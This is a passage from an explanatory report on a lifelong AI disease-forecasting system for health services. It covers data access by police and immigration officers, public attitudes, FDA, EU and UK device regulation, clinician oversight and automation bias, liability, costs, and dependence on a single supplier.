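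Insurers can also receive more data than they need through carelessness. In February 2026 the regulator, the ICO, reprimanded a GP practice that had sent an insurer too much of a terminally ill patient's medical history (*GP surgery reprimanded after excessive medical history of terminally ill patient sent*, 2026). Staff had no written procedure for such requests. The same mistake would be more serious with a lifelong record, because it would contain more information to send.

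### Police and immigration authorities

Police sometimes want data that a health service collected for care. In 2022, New Jersey's public defender sued the state, alleging that police had used a blood spot taken for newborn screening to link the child's father to a 1996 sexual assault. At the time, the state kept such samples for 23 years. It later cut this to two years for most of them. In England, a doctor may give police information without the patient's consent to help prevent or solve a serious crime, and a court can order disclosure.

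Immigration officers have used health records on a larger scale. In 2016 Britain's Home Office made more than 8,000 requests for patients' details, such as addresses, over 11 months. The government largely ended the practice in 2018 after doctors and MPs warned that it would frighten ill people away from care. In July 2025 the Associated Press reported that American immigration officers would get access to personal data on 79 million people enrolled in Medicaid. A federal judge blocked this for the states that had sued, but later allowed officers to use basic details, including addresses.

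In both countries, officials wanted addresses more than diagnoses. De-identifying research data does not prevent this, because the care record must contain an up-to-date address. Only a legal ban, which a later government could repeal, or not collecting the data would prevent such uses. People who avoid doctors for fear of deportation also have gaps in their records, so a warning system would have the least information about them.

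### What the public accepts

In surveys, people's willingness to share their health data depends heavily on who will use it. Middleton and colleagues (2020) asked 36,268 people in 22 countries about donating their DNA and health data for research. They were most willing to donate to a doctor and least willing to donate to a profit-making researcher. In a 2016 Ipsos MORI survey for the Wellcome Trust, 54% of British adults supported commercial access to health data for research, while 17% rejected it under any circumstances. The Pew Research Center found in 2020 that 48% of Americans thought it acceptable for DNA testing companies to share customers' data with police to help solve crimes, while 33% thought it unacceptable.

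People who have time to discuss the details tend to attach conditions to their support. In 2021, 133 people took part in a British public dialogue on sequencing newborns' genomes, run for Genomics England and the national screening committee. They broadly supported looking for treatable childhood diseases but were more cautious about diseases that begin in adulthood.

People's actions can differ from their survey answers. In 2021 the NHS announced a collection of GP data for planning and research with only a few weeks' notice. More than a million people registered a national opt-out in a single month, and the government shelved the plan. By contrast, hardly any UK Biobank participants withdrew in the month after they learned of its 2026 leak. The two groups are hard to compare, because UK Biobank's participants had volunteered for research and many had taken part for nearly 20 years. But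 a health service that builds a warning system from everybody's records will mostly use data from people who never volunteered. Members of a national group that advises on public engagement raised the Foresight case when they discussed linking health records with other government data, according to NHS England's *Steering group minutes August 2025* (2025). Several wanted the government to measure public acceptance of each use, including the controversial ones.

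## Who approves, supervises and answers for the system

If a company wants to sell the forecasting model that warned Mina's GP, data-use rules determine which records it may train the model on. Device law determines whether anyone outside the company has to check the model before doctors rely on it, which depends largely on what the company says the model is for.

### When software counts as a medical device

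In most countries, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to help diagnose, prevent or treat disease in individual patients. A program that estimates Mina's risk of diabetes so that her GP can act on it is usually a device, while one that only stores her record is not.

The United States exempts some software that advises health professionals from medical device regulation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its interpretation of this exemption in January 2026. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), exempt software must not analyse medical images or signals from tests and sensors. It must work from ordinary medical information, support a professional's judgement without replacing it, and let the professional check the basis for each recommendation.

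The guidance, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) transcribes, includes an example close to Mina's forecast. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a tool that estimates a patient's risk of future heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. But the FDA would regulate the same tool if it also used genetic variants with no established relevance or predicted events in the next 24 hours.

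A model that used only Mina's diagnoses and reported only to her GP might therefore be exempt from FDA regulation as a device. It would lose the exemption if it analysed her genome file or continuous readings from a glucose sensor, because the FDA treats both as patterns from a measuring system. It would also count as a device if it sent the warning to Mina, or if it were used for sepsis alarms, because staff would have too little time to check the reasoning.

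Even the simplest version could fail the condition about checking. The FDA gives the example of software, trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The FDA counts it as a device because doctors can't see which information it used or what most influenced the result. A model like Delphi-2M, which summarises a patient in 120 unlabelled numbers, has the same problem. Zheng (2026), in *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, proposes that models show the doctor a group of similar past patients and what happened to them. Mina's GP might then see that 110 of 500 women with similar histories developed diabetes within ten years, and could judge whether those women resembled her.

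The FDA has left some boundaries vague. It has not defined "time-critical" decisions, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). It now tolerates software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate, but the National Law Review points out that the FDA has not explained how it will judge what is appropriate. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the FDA made these changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual. The guidance is not binding and can arrive late. Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, but the FDA's final guidance did not list sepsis alarms as devices until 2022.

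### A thousand forecasts in one product

Regulators approve a device for a stated use, such as estimating the ten-year risk of type 2 diabetes in adults who don't have it, and the company has to supply evidence for that use. Delphi-2M covers 1,256 diagnoses, and a product built on it would need evidence for each forecast it displayed.

That evidence is hard to get for rare diseases. Measuring a sensitivity of 80% to within ten percentage points takes about 60 cases. If one person in 10,000 develops a disease each year, researchers would have to follow 600,000 people for a year to find that many. When many forecasts are tested, some will also pass by chance. If one useless forecast in 20 passes its test, about 50 out of 1,000 would pass even if none worked.

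The evidence for a system must also match what its maker claims it can do. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Medical world models in healthcare*, argue that comparing treatments requires stronger evidence than forecasting, including studies that follow new patients. A company that added a button showing Mina's risk "if she took a statin" would be making a new claim that needs this stronger evidence, even if the underlying model stayed the same.

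A company could apply for approval to forecast only a few diseases that have good evidence and a proven treatment, and hide the other forecasts. This would be safer, but it would give up much of the reason for building a model of 1,000 diseases.

Updates also fit poorly with the approval process, because retraining changes every forecast at once. Since 2022, American law has let companies get future changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In guidance from December 2024, the FDA asks companies to describe the planned changes, set out the tests that each new version must pass, and assess the risks.

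The plan for Mina's model might allow yearly retraining on newer records. The company could release a new version without another application if, for every approved disease, the AUC fell by no more than 0.01 and predicted rates stayed close to observed ones. Adding a new disease or sending warnings directly to patients would normally need a new application. Such a plan suits one-year forecasts better than ten-year ones, which take too long to check.

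### The rules in Europe and Britain

The EU's Medical Device Regulation explicitly covers software for predicting disease. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa on a scale from I to III, so an independent organisation called a notified body must assess it. Hospitals can build software for their own patients under lighter rules, but they may not transfer it to another organisation. A national warning system would therefore probably need a notified body's assessment.

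A device that needs a notified body also counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. According to FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, companies will have to manage risks, keep technical documents, log the system's activity automatically, provide for human oversight and show that the system is accurate. A 2026 amendment delayed these duties. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review, and the duties for AI in medical devices now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. For stand-alone high-risk systems, they start on 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

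The earlier date could also apply to a warning system, because the Act's list of stand-alone uses includes software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services. A model that only advised Mina's GP would probably follow the device timetable, but one that decided whether she qualified for a diet course might have to meet the earlier date.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period for systems already on the market before the new duties start to apply to them. These systems generally come under the duties only if their design changes significantly, so a company that updates its model often may lose this protection sooner. The Act does allow systems that keep learning after release to change in ways the company set out in its first assessment.

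In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 still apply. Companies can put many software products in class I, the lowest risk class, and declare compliance themselves. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an expert group set up by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), concluded that some of these products may need outside checks before use. It also found that the current rules make it hard to keep models up to date, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

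The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. Its main proposal is that new models work under close supervision before they receive fuller authorisation, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to a learner driver's L-plates. The commission also wants continuous monitoring, a public source of safety information on each device, and stronger enforcement powers. The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI*, 2026). This did not change the law, so for now a company can still declare a risk calculator class I if it fits the existing definition.

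Device rules also leave out some software that supplies data for the forecast. HTN reports that the MHRA does not regulate AI scribes as devices if they only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. In the earlier example, a scribe recorded a false diabetes diagnosis for Mina, which stopped her forecast from rising. A regulator could approve the forecasting model without examining the scribe that caused the error.

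### What a doctor's oversight consists of

Under the AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. For Mina's GP, this means checking that the diagnoses behind the 22% are really Mina's, looking for facts the model lacks, such as a recent blood test, and deciding whether to act. Recording the reason for the decision lets the practice see later whether doctors who overruled the model were right.

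Checking alerts takes time. The alarm in the earlier example flagged 53,750 people in a million for a single disease, or about 540 in a practice with 10,000 adults. At five minutes each, checking them would take a GP 45 hours. Alert fatigue makes careful checking even less likely.

Doctors may also accept wrong advice, a tendency called automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The right and wrong suggestions accompanied different mammograms, so part of each gap may reflect how hard the images were.

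Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose the cause of acute respiratory failure in written patient cases. Without AI, 73% of their diagnoses were correct. Advice from an ordinary model raised this to about 76%, while advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it to about 62%. One such model, for example, diagnosed pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Showing clinicians which parts of the X-ray had influenced the biased model raised accuracy only to 64%.

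On these figures, bad advice takes away about 11 percentage points and good advice adds about three. A tool that gave biased advice in more than a fifth of cases would do more harm than good. Well-tested software should do better than that overall, but it could easily be that unreliable for a group of patients with poor records.

Training may not stop doctors from being misled by wrong AI advice. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each worked through six cases with advice from a chatbot. Doctors whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 73%, while those given sound advice scored 85%.

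All three experiments used test cases, so no patient was at risk and participants may have taken less care than usual. The experiments also tested only advice that doctors could see. The FDA's definition of automation bias includes failing to act because no prompt appeared, and this error may matter more in a system that gives no warning about most people. Suppose a model misses 1,000 future cases and GPs would have noticed 300 of them unaided. If the lack of a warning reassures the GPs and they notice only 200, the system has caused 100 missed diagnoses, and its alert records would not show them.

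### Staged oversight in Utah

Regulators can also vary the amount of human checking as evidence builds up. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits the harm from a mistake.

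The more patients a stage covers, the rarer the errors it is likely to catch. If the AI makes a certain mistake with one patient in 100, the mistake has a 63% chance of appearing among the first 100 patients. If it seriously harms one in 1,000, there is only a 39% chance of seeing a case among the first 500. Even if reviewers find no errors in 500 patients, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%. At 20 prescriptions a week, the sample would take almost a year to cover another 1,000 patients.

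These stages suit acne prescriptions because a physician can judge each prescription immediately, but a reviewer can't tell whether Mina's 22% is right by looking at it. For a warning system, a health service could base the stages on outcomes. For example, it could let software book blood tests without a GP's approval only after a year in which the share of abnormal results matched the forecasts.

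If software is allowed to do more on its own in stages, there also needs to be a way to move it back to an earlier stage. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026), a framework for supervising AI that arranges care, includes rules that automatically reduce what the software may do alone when its results worsen. Wu, Nagori and colleagues have demonstrated the framework only on past hospital records.

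### Monitoring after release

Approval shows that a model worked on the company's test patients. The University of Cambridge's AI programme, ai@cam (2026), argues that each healthcare organisation must also ask whether its own staff are using the system safely for their particular purpose. A hospital can begin with a silent trial, in which the model makes forecasts that staff can't see. Because the forecasts don't affect treatment, the hospital can fairly compare them with what happens to patients.

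A silent trial of a sepsis warning system produces results within weeks, but for a ten-year forecast it can reveal only early problems, such as missing data or too many alarms. A silent trial is also useful before an update. If the old and new versions each flag 50,000 people, but 15,000 people on the new list were not on the old one, doctors can examine some of the changed cases before anyone loses a warning.

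Local validation compares forecasts with outcomes among a hospital's own patients. A threshold that suits one hospital may not suit another, as Epic's sepsis alert showed. A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 people who developed the disease. If a disease affects 0.5% of adults each year, a practice with 10,000 adults would need two years to see that many cases, so practices would have to pool their results.

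These checks have to continue because of drift. Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation, quoted by the MHRA, said the real test of the British reforms would be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the scale now needed. AI Airlock, the MHRA's programme for testing ways to regulate AI devices, has begun a new phase on monitoring after release, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026).

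Companies must report serious incidents to regulators, usually within 30 days in the United States and 15 in the EU and Great Britain, but somebody has to notice the incident first. If the software fails to warn about a patient who then develops kidney disease, that patient looks like any other new patient, and the doctor has no reason to suspect the software. Regular statistics on missed cases would reveal these failures better than individual reports. The British commission wants manufacturers to report more often on how their devices perform, including when performance gets worse.

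Someone must also have the power to switch a model off quickly. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital deactivated its Epic sepsis alert, without having to wait for Epic or the FDA, because the pandemic had changed its patients and the software was producing false alarms (Finlayson et al., 2021). Under the AI Act, organisations that use a high-risk system will have to suspend it if they have reason to think it endangers patients, and tell the company and the authorities. For a lifelong warning system, switching off the forecast for one disease would be safer than stopping everything, provided that GPs knew which warnings had stopped and had an older tool, such as QRISK, to use instead.

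### Who is liable

In England and Wales, a patient has to bring a claim against a person or an organisation, not the software. Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* reports that a legal taskforce chaired by the Master of the Rolls, one of England's most senior judges, has confirmed that AI has no legal personality there.

The developer may be responsible for a faulty model or for failing to disclose its limits, such as unreliable forecasts for people over 80. The health service may be responsible for setting a poor threshold or sending alerts to an inbox that nobody reads. The doctor is responsible for what they do with a warning they have seen. The British commission wants contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers to set out each side's duties, so that frontline staff don't carry all the responsibility once a product is in use.

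If Mina's GP ignored the 22% warning and she developed diabetes at 40, an English court would ask whether a responsible body of GPs would have done the same, and whether their reasons were logical. The GP would have a weak defence, because national guidance already recommends a yearly blood test after diabetes in pregnancy. If a warning rested only on the model, a GP who had recorded a sensible reason for dismissing it would have a much stronger defence.

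Mina would also have to prove that the GP's mistake probably caused her illness. If the diet course would have lowered her risk from 22% to 12%, it would have prevented ten of every 22 cases, or 45%. English courts require more than 50%, and since *Gregg v Scott* (2005) they have not normally compensated patients for losing a smaller chance of avoiding harm. Her claim for the diabetes itself could therefore fail even if the GP was clearly careless, as could a claim over any preventive treatment that stops fewer than half of cases. Some American states do compensate patients for a lost chance.

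Juries may nevertheless be hard on doctors who overrule a warning. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) gave 1,334 American adults a description of a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. In the brain bleed case, 73% sided with the patient if AI had spotted the bleed, compared with 50% if AI had missed it too. The share siding with the patient fell from 73% to 60% when participants learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false alarms. Doctors who fear such verdicts may order tests after every warning, including those they think are wrong, which would undo much of the benefit of human judgement.

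If the system gives no warning, the patient's claim is more likely to be against the developer or the health service. A model with 80% sensitivity misses one case in five even when it works as described, so a missed case does not prove a defect. The patient would have to show that the model performed worse than people were entitled to expect, which is difficult without access to its data and code. In Britain, it is also unclear whether the 1987 product liability law covers software supplied on its own.

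The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes such claims easier for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly covers software, including faults that a company introduces through updates. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if its complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market or was substantially modified, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. If a system gave a newborn a false all-clear in 2027 for a disease that begins at 60, the right to compensation would end decades before the disease appeared.

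## What it costs and who pays

Every step costs money, from joining records and sequencing genomes to checking alarms and treating people, and so do approval, monitoring and legal claims. No government appears to have published a price for the whole system, so any estimate has to start from the costs of its parts.

### Joining the records

The official assessment of England's single patient record estimates that it will cost £32.8 million, all in the first year, and bring benefits worth £109.6 million over ten years, Pulse reported. RPC (2026), an opinion from the committee that checks such assessments, gives the record's net value as £76.8 million. The benefits come from fewer duplicate tests, cheaper reporting of safety incidents and time saved for patients. The costs, which could range from £10.2 million to £55.1 million, cover staff time to learn the new rules, administration and connecting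 each provider.

These figures leave out the cost of building and running the record. The government's *Impact statement 10 Year Health Plan* lists development, data integration and supplier contracts as costs but gives no prices, and it warns that officials tend to underestimate both the cost and the duration of such projects. The Federated Data Platform, which links data across NHS trusts, gives a rough idea of the scale. *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that NHS England awarded Palantir the contract for the platform in 2023, for up to £330 million over seven years. That maximum is ten times the cost in the record's assessment.

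The estimated benefits could also be too low. The government cites research estimating that London's shared care record saved between £7.9 million and £44.4 million in three years. London has about 9 million people, so at the same saving per person, a shared record for all of England would save between £170 million and £950 million over ten years. But London and many other areas already have shared records, so a national one would add less than this.

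### Sequencing, storing and rereading genomes

The government puts the price of sequencing a genome in 2025 at $200. Prices like that usually cover only the chemicals for a large machine running near capacity. Omnicuris' *Genomic newborn screening costs analysis* put the Generation Study's full cost at £1,208 per baby, or £963 without the research activities. Sequencing made up 58% of the full cost, so the study would still have cost about £500 per baby if sequencing had been free. Older estimates are higher. *The cost and cost-effectiveness of whole-exome and whole-genome sequencing* (McElwee, Sansom and colleagues, 2026) found costs of £2,114 to £4,423 per genome, including analysis and interpretation, for years up to 2019.

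Sequencing the roughly 570,000 babies born in England each year would cost about £550 million annually, at £963 each. The Analytical Scientist's *UK plans nationwide DNA sequencing of newborns* (2025) links the plan to a £650 million government commitment, which would cover about 14 months at that rate. However, the money is for genomics research in general, not specifically for newborn sequencing, according to Gold Radio's *Every baby in the UK to receive DNA testing*.

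Adding one disease to an existing heel-prick programme is far cheaper than sequencing each newborn's genome. *Cost–Effectiveness of Newborn Screening for X-Linked Adrenoleukodystrophy in the Netherlands* puts the cost of screening for one inherited disorder of the brain and adrenal glands at €2.39 per newborn, or €40,630 for each case found. The Generation Study had confirmed a condition in 0.14% of babies. At £963 per baby, that is about £690,000 for each confirmed case, or about £275,000 if every suspected case turned out to be real.

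Storing a genome is cheap, but the cost recurs every year. If a full genome file takes up 50 gigabytes and storage costs 1p per gigabyte a month, each genome costs £6 a year to store. A country that adds 570,000 genomes a year would then be paying £34 million a year after a decade. Keeping only the list of variants would cost very little, but laboratories could not then recheck parts that the first software misread.

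If a yearly rereading of those 5.7 million genomes flagged 1% for a scientist to review at £100 each, the reviews would add £5.7 million a year. McElwee and colleagues found no study that put a value on rereading, though they think the value is probably positive. They also note that waiting can be worthwhile when prices are falling. The case for waiting is strong for heart disease, because a baby's polygenic score for it has little use for decades, but it fails for childhood diseases that need treatment within weeks.

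### Running models and checking alarms

A model as small as Delphi-2M can run on an ordinary computer, so its forecasts cost almost nothing. The main costs are connecting the model to patients' records, testing and monitoring it, and following up its warnings.

In the earlier example of one million adults, the model flagged 53,750 people, of whom 4,000 would develop the disease within a year. Checking everyone flagged, at an illustrative £300 each, would cost £16.1 million, or about £4,030 for each true case flagged, before any treatment.

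Losses at later steps raise the cost of each case prevented. Suppose again that 60% of those flagged attend and that treatment prevents a quarter of cases, and also that the check identifies future cases perfectly and treatment costs £1,000 per person. The table compares the original model with one that has the same sensitivity but 99% specificity.

| | 95% specificity | 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|
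| People flagged | 53,750 | 13,950 |
| People who attend a check | 32,250 | 8,370 |
| Cost of checks | £9.7 million | £2.5 million |
| Cost of treating 2,400 future cases | £2.4 million | £2.4 million |
| Cases prevented | 600 | 600 |
| Cost per case prevented | £20,125 | £8,185 |

If a case of the disease costs the health service £10,000, then for each case prevented, the first model adds about £10,100 to spending and the second saves about £1,800. Both prevent the same number of cases, so the difference comes entirely from false alarms.

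Hospital alerts cost less to follow up because the patient is already there and the first check is short. Epic's revised sepsis model produced 21 to 35 alerts per case. If each took a nurse five minutes at £30 an hour, the checks would cost £50 to £90 per case. If the alerts prevented one death in every 100 cases, that would be £5,000 to £9,000 per life saved. This would be excellent value, but the pooled sepsis trials left it uncertain whether the alerts save lives.

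### The cost of a year in good health

Economists compare programmes for different diseases using the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). A year in full health counts as one QALY and a year in poor health as less. A treatment that raises someone's health from 0.7 to 0.9 for ten years gains them two QALYs.

cost per QALY = extra cost of the programme / extra QALYs it brings

In England, NICE's usual limit was for many years £20,000 to £30,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY). NICE can give QALYs up to 1.7 times the weight for the most severe diseases, which raises the upper limit to £51,000. *Estimating the value of genomic newborn screening in England* (Lee, Stawowczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses that limit to calculate the health gain needed to justify the cost of newborn sequencing. It assumes that sequencing costs £1,200 per baby and that 0.44% of babies have a disease, which comes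 to about £273,000 per affected baby. At £51,000 per QALY, the programme must gain each affected baby about 5.4 QALYs on average.

The requirement depends heavily on the share of babies who are affected. If 0.341% are affected, it rises to 6.9 QALYs. At the 0.14% that the Generation Study had confirmed, it would be about 17. The calculation counts only the cost of screening, so including expensive treatments would raise the requirement further.

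Some diseases would meet it and others would not. In the Dutch study, screening gave a child with adrenoleukodystrophy 1.7 more QALYs by the age of 18. *A cost-utility analysis of newborn screening for spinal muscular atrophy in Canada* estimates that finding 37 babies with the disease would gain 872 QALYs, or more than 23 each, although the plausible range for the total runs from a loss of 193 to a gain of 2,328. But England is adding spinal muscular atrophy to routine screening with a test for one gene, so little of that gain could be credited to whole-genome sequencing.

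Direct evidence is scarce. Only five of the 130 studies that McElwee and colleagues reviewed covered prenatal, newborn or healthy-population screening, and *Evaluating whole genome sequencing for rare diseases* concludes that the cost-effectiveness of sequencing newborns is unknown. medConfidential (2025) argues that the NHS already sequences the babies who would benefit. That is a fair point about babies who are visibly ill, and sequencing them early appears to save money. In *Rapid genome sequencing compared with a gene panel* (2025), sequencing critically ill infants early saved about $159,000 per patient over a year, compared with starting with a narrower test. But medConfidential's argument doesn't cover babies without symptoms, such as the one in the Generation Study who had an eye cancer.

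There are more studies of polygenic scores, but they are based on weak evidence. *Weighing the evidence on costs and benefits of polygenic risk-based approaches* (Siena, Baccolini and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 24 economic evaluations. Most favoured the scores, but most also modelled hypothetical people and gave little attention to the cost of running the service.

A key assumption is that the polygenic score changes treatment. In a British pilot with 836 people, adding the score to QRISK left eligibility for statins unchanged for 90%, moved 5% above the threshold and moved 5% below it, according to *Assessment of the value of polygenic risk scores*. The same number of people would be offered statins, so the score is worth paying for only if the benefit to the people it adds is clearly greater than the loss to those it removes.

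Who gets tested matters just as much. At a hypothetical price of £50 per test, the British modelling study described earlier implies that the NHS would spend £287,500 for each heart attack or similar event prevented if it tested everyone aged 40 to 75, and £17,000 if it tested only those whose ordinary risk is between 5% and 10%.

Some published results look implausibly good. *Cost-effectiveness of genetic risk-stratified screening for breast cancer in Taiwan* estimates a cost of $76 per QALY, based on a gain of almost one QALY for every woman screened. About 57 in 1,000 women in the model develop breast cancer, so each of them would have to gain about 17 years in full health on average. *The Cost Effectiveness of Genomic Medicine in Cancer Control* cites a Singapore model in which screening by polygenic score saved $2,722 per person, but Siena and colleagues gave that model the second-lowest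 quality rating of the 24 they rated. The economic case for testing for rare variants is stronger. Population-wide genetic testing for breast and ovarian cancer risk was cost-effective or cost-saving in all 12 studies in the cancer review, most of which looked at rare, high-risk variants.

### Whether prevention saves money

Some prevention saves money. In the Canadian model, screening for spinal muscular atrophy cut costs by about 146 million Canadian dollars for one year's births. Affected children need expensive care whether or not they are screened, and those who start treatment early do better.

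Other programmes improve health at a low cost but don't save money. In a Chinese model, *Estimated cost-effectiveness of early screening strategies for newborn hearing impairment*, adding a genetic test to newborn hearing checks cost $1,563 per QALY. Part of the benefit came from preventing deafness in children whose genes make certain medicines dangerous to their hearing, which is cheap to do by avoiding those medicines.

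Much prevention costs considerably more. *A Systematic Review of Metachromatic Leukodystrophy Newborn Screening* describes a British model in which screening for this fatal inherited disease of the nervous system would find about seven treatable babies a year instead of fewer than three, at £33,212 per quality-adjusted life year. Total spending would rise, mainly because more children would receive gene therapy.

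That price is within the limit for severe diseases, but the money has to come from other patients' care. Claxton and colleagues (2015) estimated that the NHS gained one QALY for about every £13,000 it spent in 2008. If the figure is now £20,000, other patients would lose about 1.7 QALYs for each one the screening gained.

Cohen, Neumann and Weinstein (2008) found that most preventive measures in the published economic literature added to costs, and that about the same share of them saved money as of treatments. People who avoid one disease live to get others. Van Baal and colleagues (2008) estimated that healthy-living people in the Netherlands cost the health service more from age 20 until death than smokers or obese people did, because they lived longer. Longer life is the purpose of prevention, so this is not an argument against it, but it is a reason not to rely on savings to fund the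 system.

The UK government cites an estimate that halving the growth of chronic illness could reduce the growth in health spending by about £200 billion by 2040. The estimate assumes this halving, so it isn't evidence that a warning system would achieve it. The government acknowledges that previous attempts to move the NHS towards prevention had limited success. A 2023 pilot in Wolverhampton that rewarded healthier habits cost £3.8 million, and participants walked 256 more steps and exercised 1.9 more minutes.

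### Who pays and who gains

The organisation that pays for a warning often isn't the one that saves money when the warning works. RPC says English providers have little incentive to join up their records partly because the benefits appear elsewhere in the system. If a GP practice spends an hour checking Mina's diabetes alarm, it pays for the appointment, while a hospital avoids the cost of treating complications 20 years later. The practice would need extra funding for the checks, and Pulse asked the government whether it would reimburse providers for introducing the record. Small private providers such as care homes and dentists face an estimated cost of £22,000 each.

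A tax-funded health service at least covers the same person for life, but an American insurer may not. If 20% of its members leave each year, only about 11% remain after ten years. The insurer therefore pays for the whole diet course but keeps about a ninth of a saving that arrives a decade later. Medicare, the federal programme that covers most Americans from the age of 65, receives much of the rest. This gives insurers more reason to pay for a sepsis alert than for genome sequencing.

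Hospitals gain from prevention when they receive a fixed sum per patient and lose income when they are paid for each treatment. Governments and employers gain if people stay in work. Drug companies gain when screening finds more patients for an expensive treatment, and the price they set determines how much of the benefit is left for the health service. Patients gain the most when a warning is right, but the 49,750 people with false alarms in the example would lose time and peace of mind without any benefit, and might also get a bill in countries with high charges for tests.

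### Depending on one supplier

A health service that relies on one company for its records or forecasts can find it too expensive to leave. If moving to a rival would cost £50 million, the current supplier can charge almost £50 million more than the rival before a move pays off.

The NHS's contract with Palantir shows how a health service can become locked into a supplier if no replacement is ready when the contract allows it to leave. Contracts Finder's *Federated Data Platform and Associated Services* (2025) gives an initial term to February 2027 and a value of £182 million. Ministers could have ended the contract then, but they chose a two-year extension after a review concluded that changing supplier within four months would be too disruptive, according to Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026). Stan reports that the search for the next supplier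 will start in the second half of 2027 and take 18 months, and that the health minister James Frith told MPs the NHS should avoid "being locked into any single technology".

The government has promised to use several suppliers for the single patient record, with none dominating, according to Pulse. It had not chosen any of them when it made the promise. The NHS could still become dependent on them if each controls a part that nobody else can replace. A lifelong system would need contracts that let the NHS export every record, genome and past forecast in an open format, and regular tests that another company can load them. The NHS would also need to own the alarm thresholds and the records of how each model performed, because otherwise a new supplier could not show that its forecasts were as good as the old ones.
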